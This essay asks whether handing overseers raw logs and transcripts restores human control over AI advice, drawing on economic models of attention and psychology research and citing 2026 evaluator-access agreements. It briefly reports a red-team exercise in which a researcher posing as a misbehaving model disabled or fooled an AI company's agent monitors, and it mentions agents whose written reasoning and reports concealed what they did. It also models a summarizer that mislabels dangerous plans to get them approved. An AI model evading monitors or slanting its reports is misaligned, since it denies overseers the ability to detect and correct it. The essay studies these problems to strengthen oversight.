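# Does access to raw data restore human control over AI advice?

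## What overseers would be given and what control it is meant to restore

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person or public body keeps the right to approve, stop or reverse what an AI system does. That right is worth less when the overseer also depends on AI to know what they are deciding. To remedy this, researchers, AI companies and lawmakers have proposed several ways of giving people the underlying evidence as well as an AI's account of it.

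Suppose an official has the authority to approve or refuse a plan to change the software that controls a regional power grid. AI systems have tested the plan for months and produced 10,000 pages of logs. Another AI has condensed the logs into a two-page brief recommending approval. Nobody can overrule the official, but everything she knows about the plan comes from the brief. If forty pages of the logs show the backup system failing and the brief omits them, she will approve a plan that she would otherwise have refused.

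The official is the overseer, the person who has the right to decide and must judge what an AI system reports or does. The AI that wrote the brief is an interpreter, as a human adviser in the same position would be. The 10,000 pages are the raw record, evidence that nobody has yet selected, condensed or interpreted for her. Full disclosure would make all of it available to her.

### Holding a decision and determining it

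The official has formal authority, which is the right to decide, but lacks real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997) draw this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* and use a model of a boss and a subordinate to work out how one person can have formal authority while another has real authority.

Several projects look identical until someone investigates them. The boss learns what they are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise the odds by putting in more effort. If the boss has learned the facts, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If she has not and the subordinate has, he proposes his favourite, which on average is worth only a fraction α of B to her. She approves it anyway. Her expected payoff is

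E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (her cost of investigating).

In an invented example, the best plan is worth 100 to the official, the interpreter's favourite is worth 60 to her on average, and the interpreter knows the facts 90% of the time. If she is informed 10% of the time, the interpreter's proposal decides 81% of cases, and her expected gain is 58.6 before subtracting the effort of her own reading. If she is informed 80% of the time, with the same legal powers, the proposal decides only 18% of cases and her gain rises to 90.8.

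An uninformed boss does best by approving the proposal. At least one project in the model is so bad that a blind pick would on average leave her worse off than doing nothing, whereas she can expect to gain something from a proposal by someone who partly shares her interests. Aghion and Tirole conclude that an overloaded boss keeps every formal power but endorses many projects that are not the best ones for her.

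The result depends on the assumption, given in a footnote, that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the boss worse off than no project at all. Suppose instead that one of the projects he might like would harm her, and that the information is "hard", which in the model means that she can verify it instantly and at no cost once he hands it over. Then she can refuse to sign until he produces proof that rules out the harmful project. Similarly, the official could withhold her signature until the brief cites the pages on which the backup held. If the information is "soft", the boss cannot verify it, so a recommendation is only a suggestion and she has no proof to demand.

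Aghion and Tirole were writing about employees who care about their careers and perks. Their model also applies to an AI interpreter with no such interests if its training or instructions tilt its recommendations away from the official's aims, so that α falls below 1.

From 2017, police in the English city of Durham used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, an algorithm that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but in practice frequently followed the score, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The briefing borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. However, frequent agreement is not enough by itself to establish who was in control, because officers who checked every score carefully and found most of them sound would also have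 followed them frequently.

Cases of disagreement would show whether an overseer has control. From here on, an overseer has effective control when her decision follows the facts and her own aims even when the interpreter would prefer another decision. The usual definitions go by results instead. EDPS calls oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, measure it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Both are sensible aims, but an official who signs whatever a well-behaved AI sends her may get excellent outcomes and still have no defence if its advice goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues come closer when they add that an overseer can intervene only if she understands that action is needed and has the power to carry it out. The official with the two-page brief has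 the power, and raw-data access is meant to give her the understanding.

### Who proposes to hand over what

Much of the current debate concerns AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The basic record of an agent's work is its transcript, the sequence of its messages, its tool calls (such as a command to run a program or a request for a web page) and their results. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer or act, and this text is called the chain of thought. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the chain of thought among the things an overseer would have to follow, along with the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it passes to them, its plans and its exchanges with other software modules.

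METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, obtained unusually wide access for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and non-public information, such as how their own staff use the models. One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model's chain of thought serves roughly the same purpose as those notes, and I know of no plainer argument for giving it to overseers.

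However, this was one exercise at one company, and a model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence than a person's private notes. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents produced reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions.

That summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, METR asked for more access. It called on companies to open their worst incidents to independent investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and run automated classifiers over the training data to find out how often similar things happened during training. METR conceded that a full investigation could take weeks or months.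 In October, while the terms of outside access were being negotiated, it also asked for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about what a company had withheld.

Evaluators working inside a laboratory would not have to wait for an incident. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving independent evaluators the same access as an employee. He wanted them to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

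The companies and the evaluators then argued over who could publish what. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Ten days later it announced its terms. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute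 publicly. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The terms support his argument, at least for Apollo. Its team of six has four months, and it may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can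 establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

All of this depends on the companies' consent. President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. As РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* notes, the accord provides for independent reviews but gives no clear instructions for conducting them. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed writing embedded evaluators into American law.

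The European Union's existing AI Act approaches the problem through system design. Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, and Article 14 requires that people oversee these systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act expects overseers to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust the machine, interpret its outputs, and be able to override or disregard them. Neither article requires overseers to read the recorded events. Mitchell and colleagues complain more generally that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do what the rules ask of them at each decision.

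### The case for handing over the record

The best argument for raw access is that, as long as the interpreter's brief is the official's only source, she cannot tell whether a plan has no faults or the brief left them out. A subordinate may also have good reason to keep her dependent on the brief. Aghion and Tirole show that, when the boss keeps formal authority, the subordinate gains from making her investigation easier only if β exceeds e. Here β is the share of his own best outcome that he can expect when she gets her way, and e is the probability that he is informed. An interpreter that nearly always knows the facts has an e close to 1, so it would gain from helping her investigate only if it agreed with her almost completely. A duty to keep the record and hand it over takes that choice away from the interpreter.

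Access to the logs can matter even if the official reads very little of them. She or a colleague can check a claim in the brief by demanding a page reference and looking it up, which moves the claim some way from soft information towards hard. An interpreter that adjusts its reports because they might be checked would have reason to be more careful, though whether any given AI system does this would need to be tested by experiment.

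Overseers can also use the record after the decision has been made. If the backup fails in March, an investigator can check what the logs contained in January and establish whether the tests missed the fault or the brief left it out. The next brief can then be improved, and someone can be held accountable for the last one. People other than the official can also investigate. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control over AI systems. More than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter asking for broad access to models and protection for the people who examine them. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. If ten people with different concerns read the record, they will look in different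 places, and a fault will stay hidden only if all of them miss it.

### Degrees of rawness

The data in all of these proposals is raw only in a relative sense. Before the official sees it, an engineer has decided which events the software logs, how often, in what format and for how long the company keeps the records. If nobody chose to log the state of the backup's switches, full disclosure will not reveal it. A complete transcript also mixes evidence of what happened with the agent's own account of it. Tool results come from outside the model, but the agent writes the chain of thought and the messages, and Mitchell and colleagues note that agents' reports can conceal failures.

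The information is selected further before it reaches the reader. The incidents in METR's Frontier Risk Report came from public documents, cases that companies reported privately, and METR's own tests, so for many of them a company had first decided what was worth reporting. OpenAI is giving Apollo "selected" models, "relevant" training data and the behaviours that its monitoring has flagged. A list of flagged behaviours omits whatever the monitors missed, which is presumably why Apollo can also examine the monitors. A person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk can be the same information a company regards as a trade secret.

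How close an overseer is to the events also matters. The six METR employees inside Anthropic see internal records, while the public sees what METR writes about them. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it cannot publish everything because some of the material would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access in return for evidence and reasoned conclusions. Although METR is more independent than the company, legislators and citizens still rely on its interpretation of the records.

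Even an official given the fullest possible record may not have time to read it. At two minutes a page, 10,000 pages would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, for one decision. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised the same difficulty about METR's team. He said employee-level access brings so much material that six people will leave some of it unreviewed. This was an opinion, not a measurement, but the reading-time estimate supports it.

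She may not understand what she reads. The forty pages on the backup may consist of voltages and error codes that mean nothing to someone without an engineer's training, so she could read them all without learning that the plan is unsafe.

If the overseer cannot manage either, she will ask someone else to read the record for her, most likely another AI. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack in 2026 had the raw logs but needed an AI to get through them. Does the second AI then have the same power as the first to steer her decision through what it puts in the summary?

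## When a reader with limited attention decides better with less

If the official could take in all 10,000 pages instantly and without effort, she would have no reason to prefer the two-page brief, however honest and well written. The best case for raw data assumes a reader like this, and the case for filtering rests on how real readers differ from her.

### What a summary cannot add

A garbling of a body of information is any version that drops, merges or blurs parts of it. The brief is a garbling of the logs. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that a garbling is never more useful than the original to someone who can process information without effort and picks the action with the best expected result. He generalised the theorem in 1953.

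An example with invented numbers shows why. Of the plans that reach the official, 70% are safe and 30% are unsafe. She gains 10 by approving a safe plan, loses 30 by approving an unsafe one, and gets 0 by refusing. If she knew nothing else, she would refuse every plan, because approving them all would lose her an average of 2 per plan (7 − 9). With the full record, she approves only the safe plans and gains an average of 7. If she instead gets a brief that leaves out the failure in one of every three unsafe plans, she approves all the safe plans and a third of the unsafe ones, and gains an average of 4 (7 − 3).

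She could reproduce the brief from the record by rolling a die whenever she saw a failure and ignoring the failure on a one or a two. She would again gain 4. She can therefore do anything with the record that she can do with the brief, so the record cannot leave her worse off.

The converse of the theorem also holds. If one source is at least as useful as another for every possible decision, then the second is a garbling of the first. Many summaries therefore can't be ranked against each other. A brief on the backup system and a brief on protection against hackers each contain something the other lacks, so which is better depends on what she has to decide. Only the full record is at least as useful as either brief for every decision.

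Information theory has a similar result, the data processing inequality. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the backup is as likely to fail as to hold, learning which it does is worth one bit, and a brief that is right 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits. Let S be the facts, X the record, and M a summary that someone makes from the record alone. Then

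I(S; X) = I(S; M) + I(S; X | M).

The left side is the record's information about the facts. The first term on the right is the summary's information about them, and the last is what the record would add for someone who already has the summary. The last term cannot be negative, so the summary cannot contain more information about the facts than the record does.

The inequality applies only to a brief written from the record alone. If an AI knows from its training that a certain error code means a dead battery, the official may learn something from its brief that she could not have got from the logs. The inequality also concerns all the information in the data, which can be far more than the usable information, the part that a reader with given skills can extract.

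### Information uses up attention

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 talk, published as *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, that more information is not always better. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, he said, much as rabbits use up lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reprints the passage at length. Simon also advised his friends to count the time they spent reading the *New York Times* as part of its cost.

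Simon also described a foreign ministry that replaced its teletypes with much faster line printers because the teletypes fell behind whenever world events were busy. Simon, quoted in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018), remarked that apparently no one had asked whether the foreign minister and the others who read the dispatches could cope with the larger volume. Giving the official 10,000 pages but no more time to read them repeats the ministry's mistake.

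His own test for a new computer or department was whether it produces less information than it spares others from receiving. An AI that reduces 10,000 pages to two pages easily passes this test. But the test measures only volume, so an AI that discarded the forty pages on the backup would pass just as well as one that kept them.

Three decades later the economist Christopher Sims turned the scarcity of attention into a mathematical theory, rational inattention. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), he modelled people who can act only on information that reaches them through a channel of limited capacity, like a slow telephone line. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) spells out the assumption that makes the inattention rational: of all the signals that contain no more information than she can handle, the decision-maker receives the one most valuable for her decision, so she misses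 what matters least to it.

### A ceiling on attention and a price for it

Sims's channel has a fixed capacity, which limits how much a reader can take in. Many later models instead assume that each additional piece of information takes some time or effort, and that the reader decides when to stop. This difference determines whether a well-meaning interpreter should ever withhold information.

Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, ask whether to give a boss "all the details" or just an "executive summary" when both sides want the same decision. If the boss has a pure capacity limit, the answer is always all the details, because she can discard what she does not need. Suppose she can absorb ten bits and would take ten bits from a summary. By the data processing inequality, what she takes from the summary contains at most ten bits about the full record, so she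 could have taken in the same thing from the record without exceeding her limit. The record therefore gives her every option the summary did, and others. Since unused capacity is worth nothing to her, she uses all of it to make the best decision she can, which is also what the interpreter wants.

When reading takes effort, the official and the interpreter no longer want exactly the same thing. They still agree about which plans to approve, but she stops reading when another hour is worth less to her than the effort, while an interpreter who cares only about the decision would like her to continue. An interpreter can sometimes get her to work harder by changing what there is to read, and Bloedel and Segal give examples in which full disclosure therefore leads to worse decisions.

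Most overseers face a mixture of two constraints: a fixed limit on their time and other uses for that time. An official who has set aside one afternoon for this plan, with nothing else to do in it, faces only the fixed limit. If she could spend the afternoon on the next plan or go home early, every hour she spends on this plan takes time from those alternatives.

Both kinds of model overstate how useful raw data would be in an office, because they ignore the length of the record. In the models, finding out whether the backup failed takes at most one bit of attention, whether the answer is on the first page or somewhere among 10,000. An official with time to read 100 of those pages, picked at random, has about a one-in-three chance of seeing any of the forty that matter. She can skip what she doesn't need only if she knows where the relevant pages are, which is a reason to give her an index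 along with the complete record.

### When holding something back improves the decision

*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models an interpreter who wants the reader to make good decisions but ignores the effort of reading. It proves that full disclosure is best for every decision and every set of preferences if and only if there are just two possible states of the world, such as "the backup works" and "the backup fails".

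With two possible states, the reader only has to learn which one is true. She may learn less than the interpreter would like, but she cannot spend her attention on the wrong question. With three or more, she also chooses which differences between the states to learn about, and she may not choose the ones that most help the decision. The interpreter can sometimes redirect her attention by withholding part of the information. The theorem therefore implies that full disclosure is not best in every case with three or more states, though it does not imply that withholding always helps.

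*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) completely solves a small example in which a teacher prepares a student for an exam where the answer to each question is true, false or uncertain. The same mathematics fits the official. Each plan she receives has a true state θ, which is equally likely to be safe (−1), unclear (0) or dangerous (+1). "Unclear" is a fact about the plan, meaning that the evidence does not settle the matter and the right response is something in between, such as a limited trial. She chooses a response a from −1 (full approval) to +1 (a complete stop). Her error is the squared distance between her response and the true state, (a − θ)², so her best response is always the average of θ under her current beliefs.

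Her beliefs are a list of three probabilities, for safe, unclear and dangerous. She starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Reading moves her to a new list, and the attention this takes costs her κ times the squared distance between the two lists. The cost parameter κ is 0.8 in this example.

Suppose she has the whole record. If she studied every case until she was certain, her beliefs would move to a list such as (0, 0, 1). The squared distance from her starting point is 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9 = 2/3, so she would spend 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.533 in attention and have an error of zero. If she read nothing, she would choose a = 0 every time, spend no attention, and have an average error of 0.667.

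She can do better than either by learning only whether each plan leans safe or dangerous. Her beliefs then become (2/3, 1/3, 0) or (0, 1/3, 2/3), and she responds with −2/3 or +2/3. She has ruled out either danger or safety, but she doesn't know whether the evidence settles the matter. Her squared error is 1/9 when the plan really is safe or dangerous, because she is off by 1/3, and 4/9 when it is unclear, because she is off by 2/3. Clear cases are twice as common, so her average squared error is 0.222. The attention she uses adds a penalty of 0.178, for a total of 0.400, the lowest she can reach.

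A simple condition explains why she stops there. Lipnowski and colleagues show that a reader pays full attention to a set of messages only if, for each pair of neighbouring messages,

|a − a′| ≥ √κ × ‖v − v′‖.

The left side is the difference between the responses to the two messages. The right side is the distance between the beliefs v and v′ that the messages produce, multiplied by the square root of the cost parameter. So telling two messages apart has to change what she does by enough to justify the effort.

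With the full truth available, the message "unclear" produces the beliefs (0, 1, 0) and "dangerous" produces (0, 0, 1). Her responses to the two messages differ by 1. The distance between the beliefs is √2, and multiplying it by √0.8 gives about 1.265. Since 1 is less than 1.265, the condition fails and she does not bother to separate unclear plans from dangerous ones. Her responses to safe and dangerous plans differ by 2, which is more than 1.265, so she does learn to separate those.

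Now the interpreter reads the record and shows her only one of the three labels for each plan. It labels all the unclear plans "unclear", along with about 21% of the safe and dangerous ones, picked at random. She knows this rule but not which plans it has affected. When she sees "unclear", she now believes (0.146, 0.707, 0.146), which is closer to her starting belief and to her beliefs after seeing the other two labels. The distance from "dangerous" falls from 1.414 to 1.118, and 1.118 × √0.8 is 1.000. Her responses to the two labels still differ by 1, so the condition holds exactly and she is just willing to read every label carefully.

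The labels "safe" and "dangerous" are now never wrong. She makes mistakes only on the clear cases that the interpreter has marked as unclear. Clear cases make up two-thirds of all plans, and the interpreter marks 21% of them as unclear. Each mistake has size 1, so the average error is 0.138. By marking some clear cases as unclear, the interpreter has cut her error by more than a third.

The relabelling works by removing a shortcut. With the raw record, she could learn which way every plan leans and skip the rest, but the labels prevent this because "unclear" covers both safe and dangerous plans. If she tried to save effort by lumping half of the "unclear" plans with the safe ones and half with the dangerous ones, her error would rise to 0.387, which is high enough to make reading the labels properly worth the effort.

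A cruder filter also beats the raw record at this cost. If the interpreter flags each plan only as "safe" or "not clearly safe", the reader responds with −1 to the first flag and +1/2 to the second. She is right about every safe plan and off by 1/2 on all the others, for an average error of 0.167.

| What the official has and does | Average error | Attention cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
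| Whole record, studied until she is certain | 0 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Whole record, read as far as suits her | 0.222 | 0.178 | 0.400 |
| Three labels, 21% of clear cases marked unclear | 0.138 | 0.361 | 0.499 |
| Two flags, "safe" or "not clearly safe" | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.433 |

The best policy depends on the cost of attention, κ. If the three states are equally likely, the formulas of Lipnowski and colleagues imply that full disclosure is best when κ is at most 0.5, because the official then reads everything anyway. Between 0.5 and about 0.86, the interpreter should mark some clear cases as unclear, and the share rises with κ from zero to a quarter. Between about 0.86 and 1.5, it should use the two flags. Between 1.5 and 2, it should divide the unclear plans between the labels "safe" and "dangerous". Above 2, the official will not read at all.

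### Whose benefit the filter serves

The last column of the table shows that the filter, though meant to help the official, leaves her worse off by her own accounting than the raw record would. Her error falls, but she spends twice as much attention, so her total rises from 0.400 to 0.499.

This is true of every filter in the model. The record contains all the information in any set of labels, so if the interpreter weighed her effort as she does, giving her the record and letting her choose would be at least as good as any filter. The argument for withholding the record therefore depends on the interpreter giving her effort less weight than she does.

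This may be reasonable in public decisions. If she approves a plan with a faulty backup, the people of the region lose their electricity, so they have good reason to care more about her error than about the time she spends on the plan. But her time also matters to them, because if a clever filter gets her to spend an hour on this plan, she can't spend that hour on the next one. The model leaves this out because it contains only one decision.

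The gain also depends on estimating her attention cost, κ, correctly. If the interpreter designs the three labels for κ = 0.8 but her κ is really 0.9, she stops reading them carefully and lumps the "unclear" plans with the others, as described above. Her error rises to 0.387, compared with 0.222 with the raw record. The two flags are much less sensitive to such mistakes. She reads them with full attention at any κ up to 1.5, and they do better than the raw record for every κ between 0.5 and 1.5. Lipnowski and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but it follows from their condition, and it suggests that someone who has to guess how busy an overseer is should prefer a coarse summary to a finely tuned one.

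Courts already filter evidence for people who have to make decisions. Lipnowski and colleagues cite a 2012 model by Lester, Persico and Visschers in which a judge chooses which evidence a jury may consider, and the jurors then choose how much of it to examine, since examining each piece takes effort. In some of the 2012 paper's examples, excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors. But a courtroom has a safeguard that the official lacks, because the lawyers generally know what the judge has excluded and can object.

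### How the advice changes with the model

Bloedel and Segal reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption, but their practical advice differs. In their model, it takes the reader effort to work out what the interpreter's message was, whereas in Lipnowski and colleagues' model it takes her effort to learn about the facts. Lipnowski and colleagues think their own model better fits processing available data, and Bloedel and Segal's better fits deciphering what someone is telling you. An overseer with raw logs is closer to the first situation, and one with a brief is closer to the second.

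The official in this model either approves a plan and receives its value, which may be positive or negative, or refuses it and receives nothing. Plans with values near zero are low-stakes cases because a wrong choice does little harm. According to *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021), an interpreter who shares the official's aims should fully reveal the low-stakes cases and merge the medium-stakes cases with the high-stakes ones.

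Bloedel, in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, explains that the most important cases get the least detail because the right action is clear-cut, so a firm recommendation is enough. The merging helps the medium-stakes plans. Suppose one plan is worth 4 to the official and another 10. If she could tell them apart, she might hardly look at the first. If she learns only that each belongs to a group worth 7 on average, she looks harder at both, and her total attention goes up.

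The interpreter also can't just send "approve" or "refuse" every time. In many models of persuasion a bare recommendation is enough, because the receiver follows it. But an inattentive receiver has to spend effort even to register the recommendation, and Bloedel and Segal find that she would sometimes ignore it. They also find that disclosure tends to need to be more informative when attention takes more effort. In the three-state example, by contrast, the interpreter starts to report the state less precisely once attention takes enough effort. Before a company could use this literature to set a rule for how much of an agent's logs to show a busy overseer, it would have to decide what kind of effort the overseer's reading involves.

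### What kind of interpreter the result supports

All these results in favour of withholding assume that the interpreter wants the same decision as the official, and that it fixes its labelling rule in advance and keeps to it. Bloedel and Segal show that if the interpreter can instead choose its words case by case, it will exaggerate the stakes to make her look more closely, even when it has exactly her aims. She will expect this and discount what it tells her, so at best she can rely on it only for the direction of the right decision.

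If the interpreter's aims differ from the reader's, the calculation no longer supports the filter. Suppose the interpreter uses the same three labels, but its goal is to get plans approved. It announces the rule under which 21% of clear cases are labeled "unclear", then gives that label to every dangerous plan. If she believes the announced rule, she gives all of those plans a limited trial instead of stopping them. Her average error is then 0.402, compared with 0.222 with the raw record. Bloedel and Segal find that an interpreter with different aims may also distract her with detail, so a long report doesn't show that the interpreter is honest.

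She could not detect the deception from any single plan. Even the honest rule labels about one dangerous plan in five "unclear", and the filter improves her decisions because she cannot tell which ones they are. A wrong label on a dangerous plan could therefore come from either interpreter. To tell the interpreters apart, she would need to know the true state of many plans and compare how often the label is wrong with how often it would be wrong under the honest rule. That requires access to the record, or to someone who has it.

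Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who responded to Simon's talk in 1971, worried about relying on any one filter. As Caulfield summarises him, he wanted organisations to accept some redundancy in how they handle information, so that no single bottleneck could eliminate something relevant. Redundancy takes up attention, which Simon wanted to save, but none of the models above assigns redundancy a value, because their interpreters never cheat.

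The reader in these models is as idealised as the interpreter. She knows how common dangerous plans are, understands the labelling rule, updates her beliefs by the laws of probability, and ignores only what is not worth her effort. If she reads little of the raw record, she knows how little she has read and moderates her response accordingly. A person who skims a long record and feels well informed would make errors that the table does not include.

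## What people do when they are given more evidence

Extra evidence never hurts an ideally rational reader, because she ignores whatever doesn't help and knows how much she has learned. Psychologists have tested whether real readers do the same since the 1960s. They give people some information, ask for a judgement and a confidence rating, then add more information and ask again. If people were ideally rational, their accuracy would not fall, and their confidence would rise only as much as their accuracy did.

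### Confidence rises faster than accuracy

Stuart Oskamp published an early experiment on this in 1965. He split a case file on a fairly normal person into four chronological parts and gave them one at a time to 32 psychologists with varying experience. After each part, the psychologists answered 25 questions about the person's personality. Their confidence rose strongly as they read more, but their accuracy barely improved, according to the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a CIA book chapter that questions whether analysts err mainly because they lack information.

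In a 1973 talk to investment researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Slovic described a similar experiment with eight expert horse-race handicappers, who predict races from past results. Each handicapper looked at a list of 88 facts about a horse, such as the weight it would carry and its jockey's record, and chose the 5 he would most want, then the best 10, 20 and 40. He then ranked the likely top five horses in each of 40 past races, which Slovic had disguised so that nobody could recognise them. He did this four times for each race, with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about each horse, and each time rated his confidence from 0 to 100 percent.

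On average, the handicappers were as accurate with 5 facts as with 40. With more facts, three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. Luck may explain some of these individual changes, since naming two fewer winners in 40 races lowers a handicapper's accuracy by five percentage points. But all eight became more confident. Their confidence matched their accuracy well with 5 facts and was too high with more.

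Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) reprints the passage of the talk that compares the two attempts. Slovic counted how often a handicapper changed his predicted winner, how often he changed any of the top five places, and how far horses moved in his ranking. By all three measures, the handicappers were less consistent when they had more facts. A handicapper who ignored the extra facts would have stayed as consistent as before. Perhaps the handicappers learned something from the extra facts but lost the benefit by combining them differently each time.

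Oskamp and Slovic both added information in steps, so by the last step each person had already judged the same case three times. Some of the extra confidence may have come from going over the case repeatedly.

*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three more studies in which extra information raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. In one, experts on college football predicted the outcomes of games from information about the teams, without learning which schools were playing (The Health Care Blog, *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). The economists' ideal reader knows her own limits, but Tsai and colleagues suggest that people do not allow for the mental limits that keep them from using additional information well.

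Overconfidence can make extra reading harmful. As in the earlier example, the official gains 10 by approving a safe plan and loses 30 by approving an unsafe one, and 70% of plans are safe. She should approve a plan only if she is more than 75% sure it is safe. Suppose that after a day with the logs she is 85% sure that plans of a certain kind are safe, when only 72% of them are. She approves them expecting to gain an average of 4 per plan, but loses an average of 1.2. Without the logs she would have refused them and lost nothing. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only if she knows how reliable her information is.

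### How much of the evidence people use

People also have a poor idea of which information they used. The CIA chapter describes an experiment in which stock-market analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities from figures such as dividend yield and earnings growth, then explained how much weight they had given each figure. The researchers also calculated the weights statistically from the predictions. At least eight studies in different fields have made this comparison, and the statistical weights always described the experts' judgements better than the experts' own accounts did. The experts thought they had considered many factors, but a few factors largely determined their judgements.

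The chapter quotes one guess about the cause, which is that people remember having looked at each factor at some point but don't notice that they rarely weighed more than one or two at a time. If this is right, an official who says she took the whole record into account may be sincere but mistaken.

People make a similar mistake about evidence they have not yet read. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) reports seven studies with over 2,000 participants, who expected to weigh more evidence before reaching a conclusion than people really do. The paper suggests that people take a stance as soon as they see the first piece of evidence, but do not foresee that they will. An official could therefore ask for all 10,000 pages, intending to weigh them, and make up her mind by page 50. The order of the pages would then strongly affect her decision.

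### When extra evidence does help

The horse-racing experiments suggest that the official would gain little from the 9,960 pages that aren't about the backup system, and might feel much surer after reading them. They don't show that she would gain nothing from the forty pages about the backup system. Each handicapper had chosen his facts in order of usefulness, so he considered the later ones less important. None of those later facts could settle a race, whereas a log entry that shows the backup failing could settle the official's decision.

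According to the CIA chapter, an analyst's accuracy improves very little when she gets more detail about factors she has already considered, or facts about factors that hardly influence her. Most of what analysts read is information of these two kinds, and it increases their confidence because a large body of data seems to support the conclusion. Accuracy improves when the analyst gets a more accurate value for a factor her judgement depends on, or a better understanding of which factors matter.

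The value of raw data therefore depends on the question. Analysts judging whether a military division is ready for combat follow settled rules about what to check, so their accuracy depends mainly on having complete and correct data. They have no such rules for predicting the politics of a foreign country, and two analysts with the same data may reach different conclusions. Checking whether a backup system passed its tests is like judging combat readiness. Determining whether an AI agent is pursuing a hidden aim is more like political forecasting, and an overseer might read thousands of pages on it without getting closer to an answer.

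In research on medical diagnosis, thorough data collection did little to improve accuracy. Medical students who said they relied on collecting information thoroughly were significantly less accurate than average. The chapter's explanation is that a doctor who starts with possible diagnoses knows which tests would distinguish between them. But the students chose their own methods, so weaker students may have collected everything because they didn't know what to look for.

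In contrast, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, found in three studies that people who gathered more information performed better. Actively open-minded thinking means being willing to look for and consider evidence against one's own view. The problem with this result is the reverse of the one with the medical students, because people who keep looking may be better thinkers to begin with. The result therefore supports choosing overseers who want to search a record more than sending everyone a longer record.

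How researchers ask about confidence can also change the answer. When asked for a range very likely to contain the true figure, people with more information sometimes make better predictions and give wider ranges, so they are less overconfident. In *Additional information*, a set of notes on this research, Collins concludes that people can partly tell useful cues from useless ones and that accuracy sometimes rises, though confidence usually rises faster.

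### Distraction and overload

A single extra fact can do harm if it draws attention away from better evidence. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans who knew the teams' names relied less on the statistics and made less accurate predictions than fans who didn't. They also earned less when they bet on their predictions, but still believed that the names had helped. A team's name is only a word or two, so the harm came from distraction rather than the amount of information.

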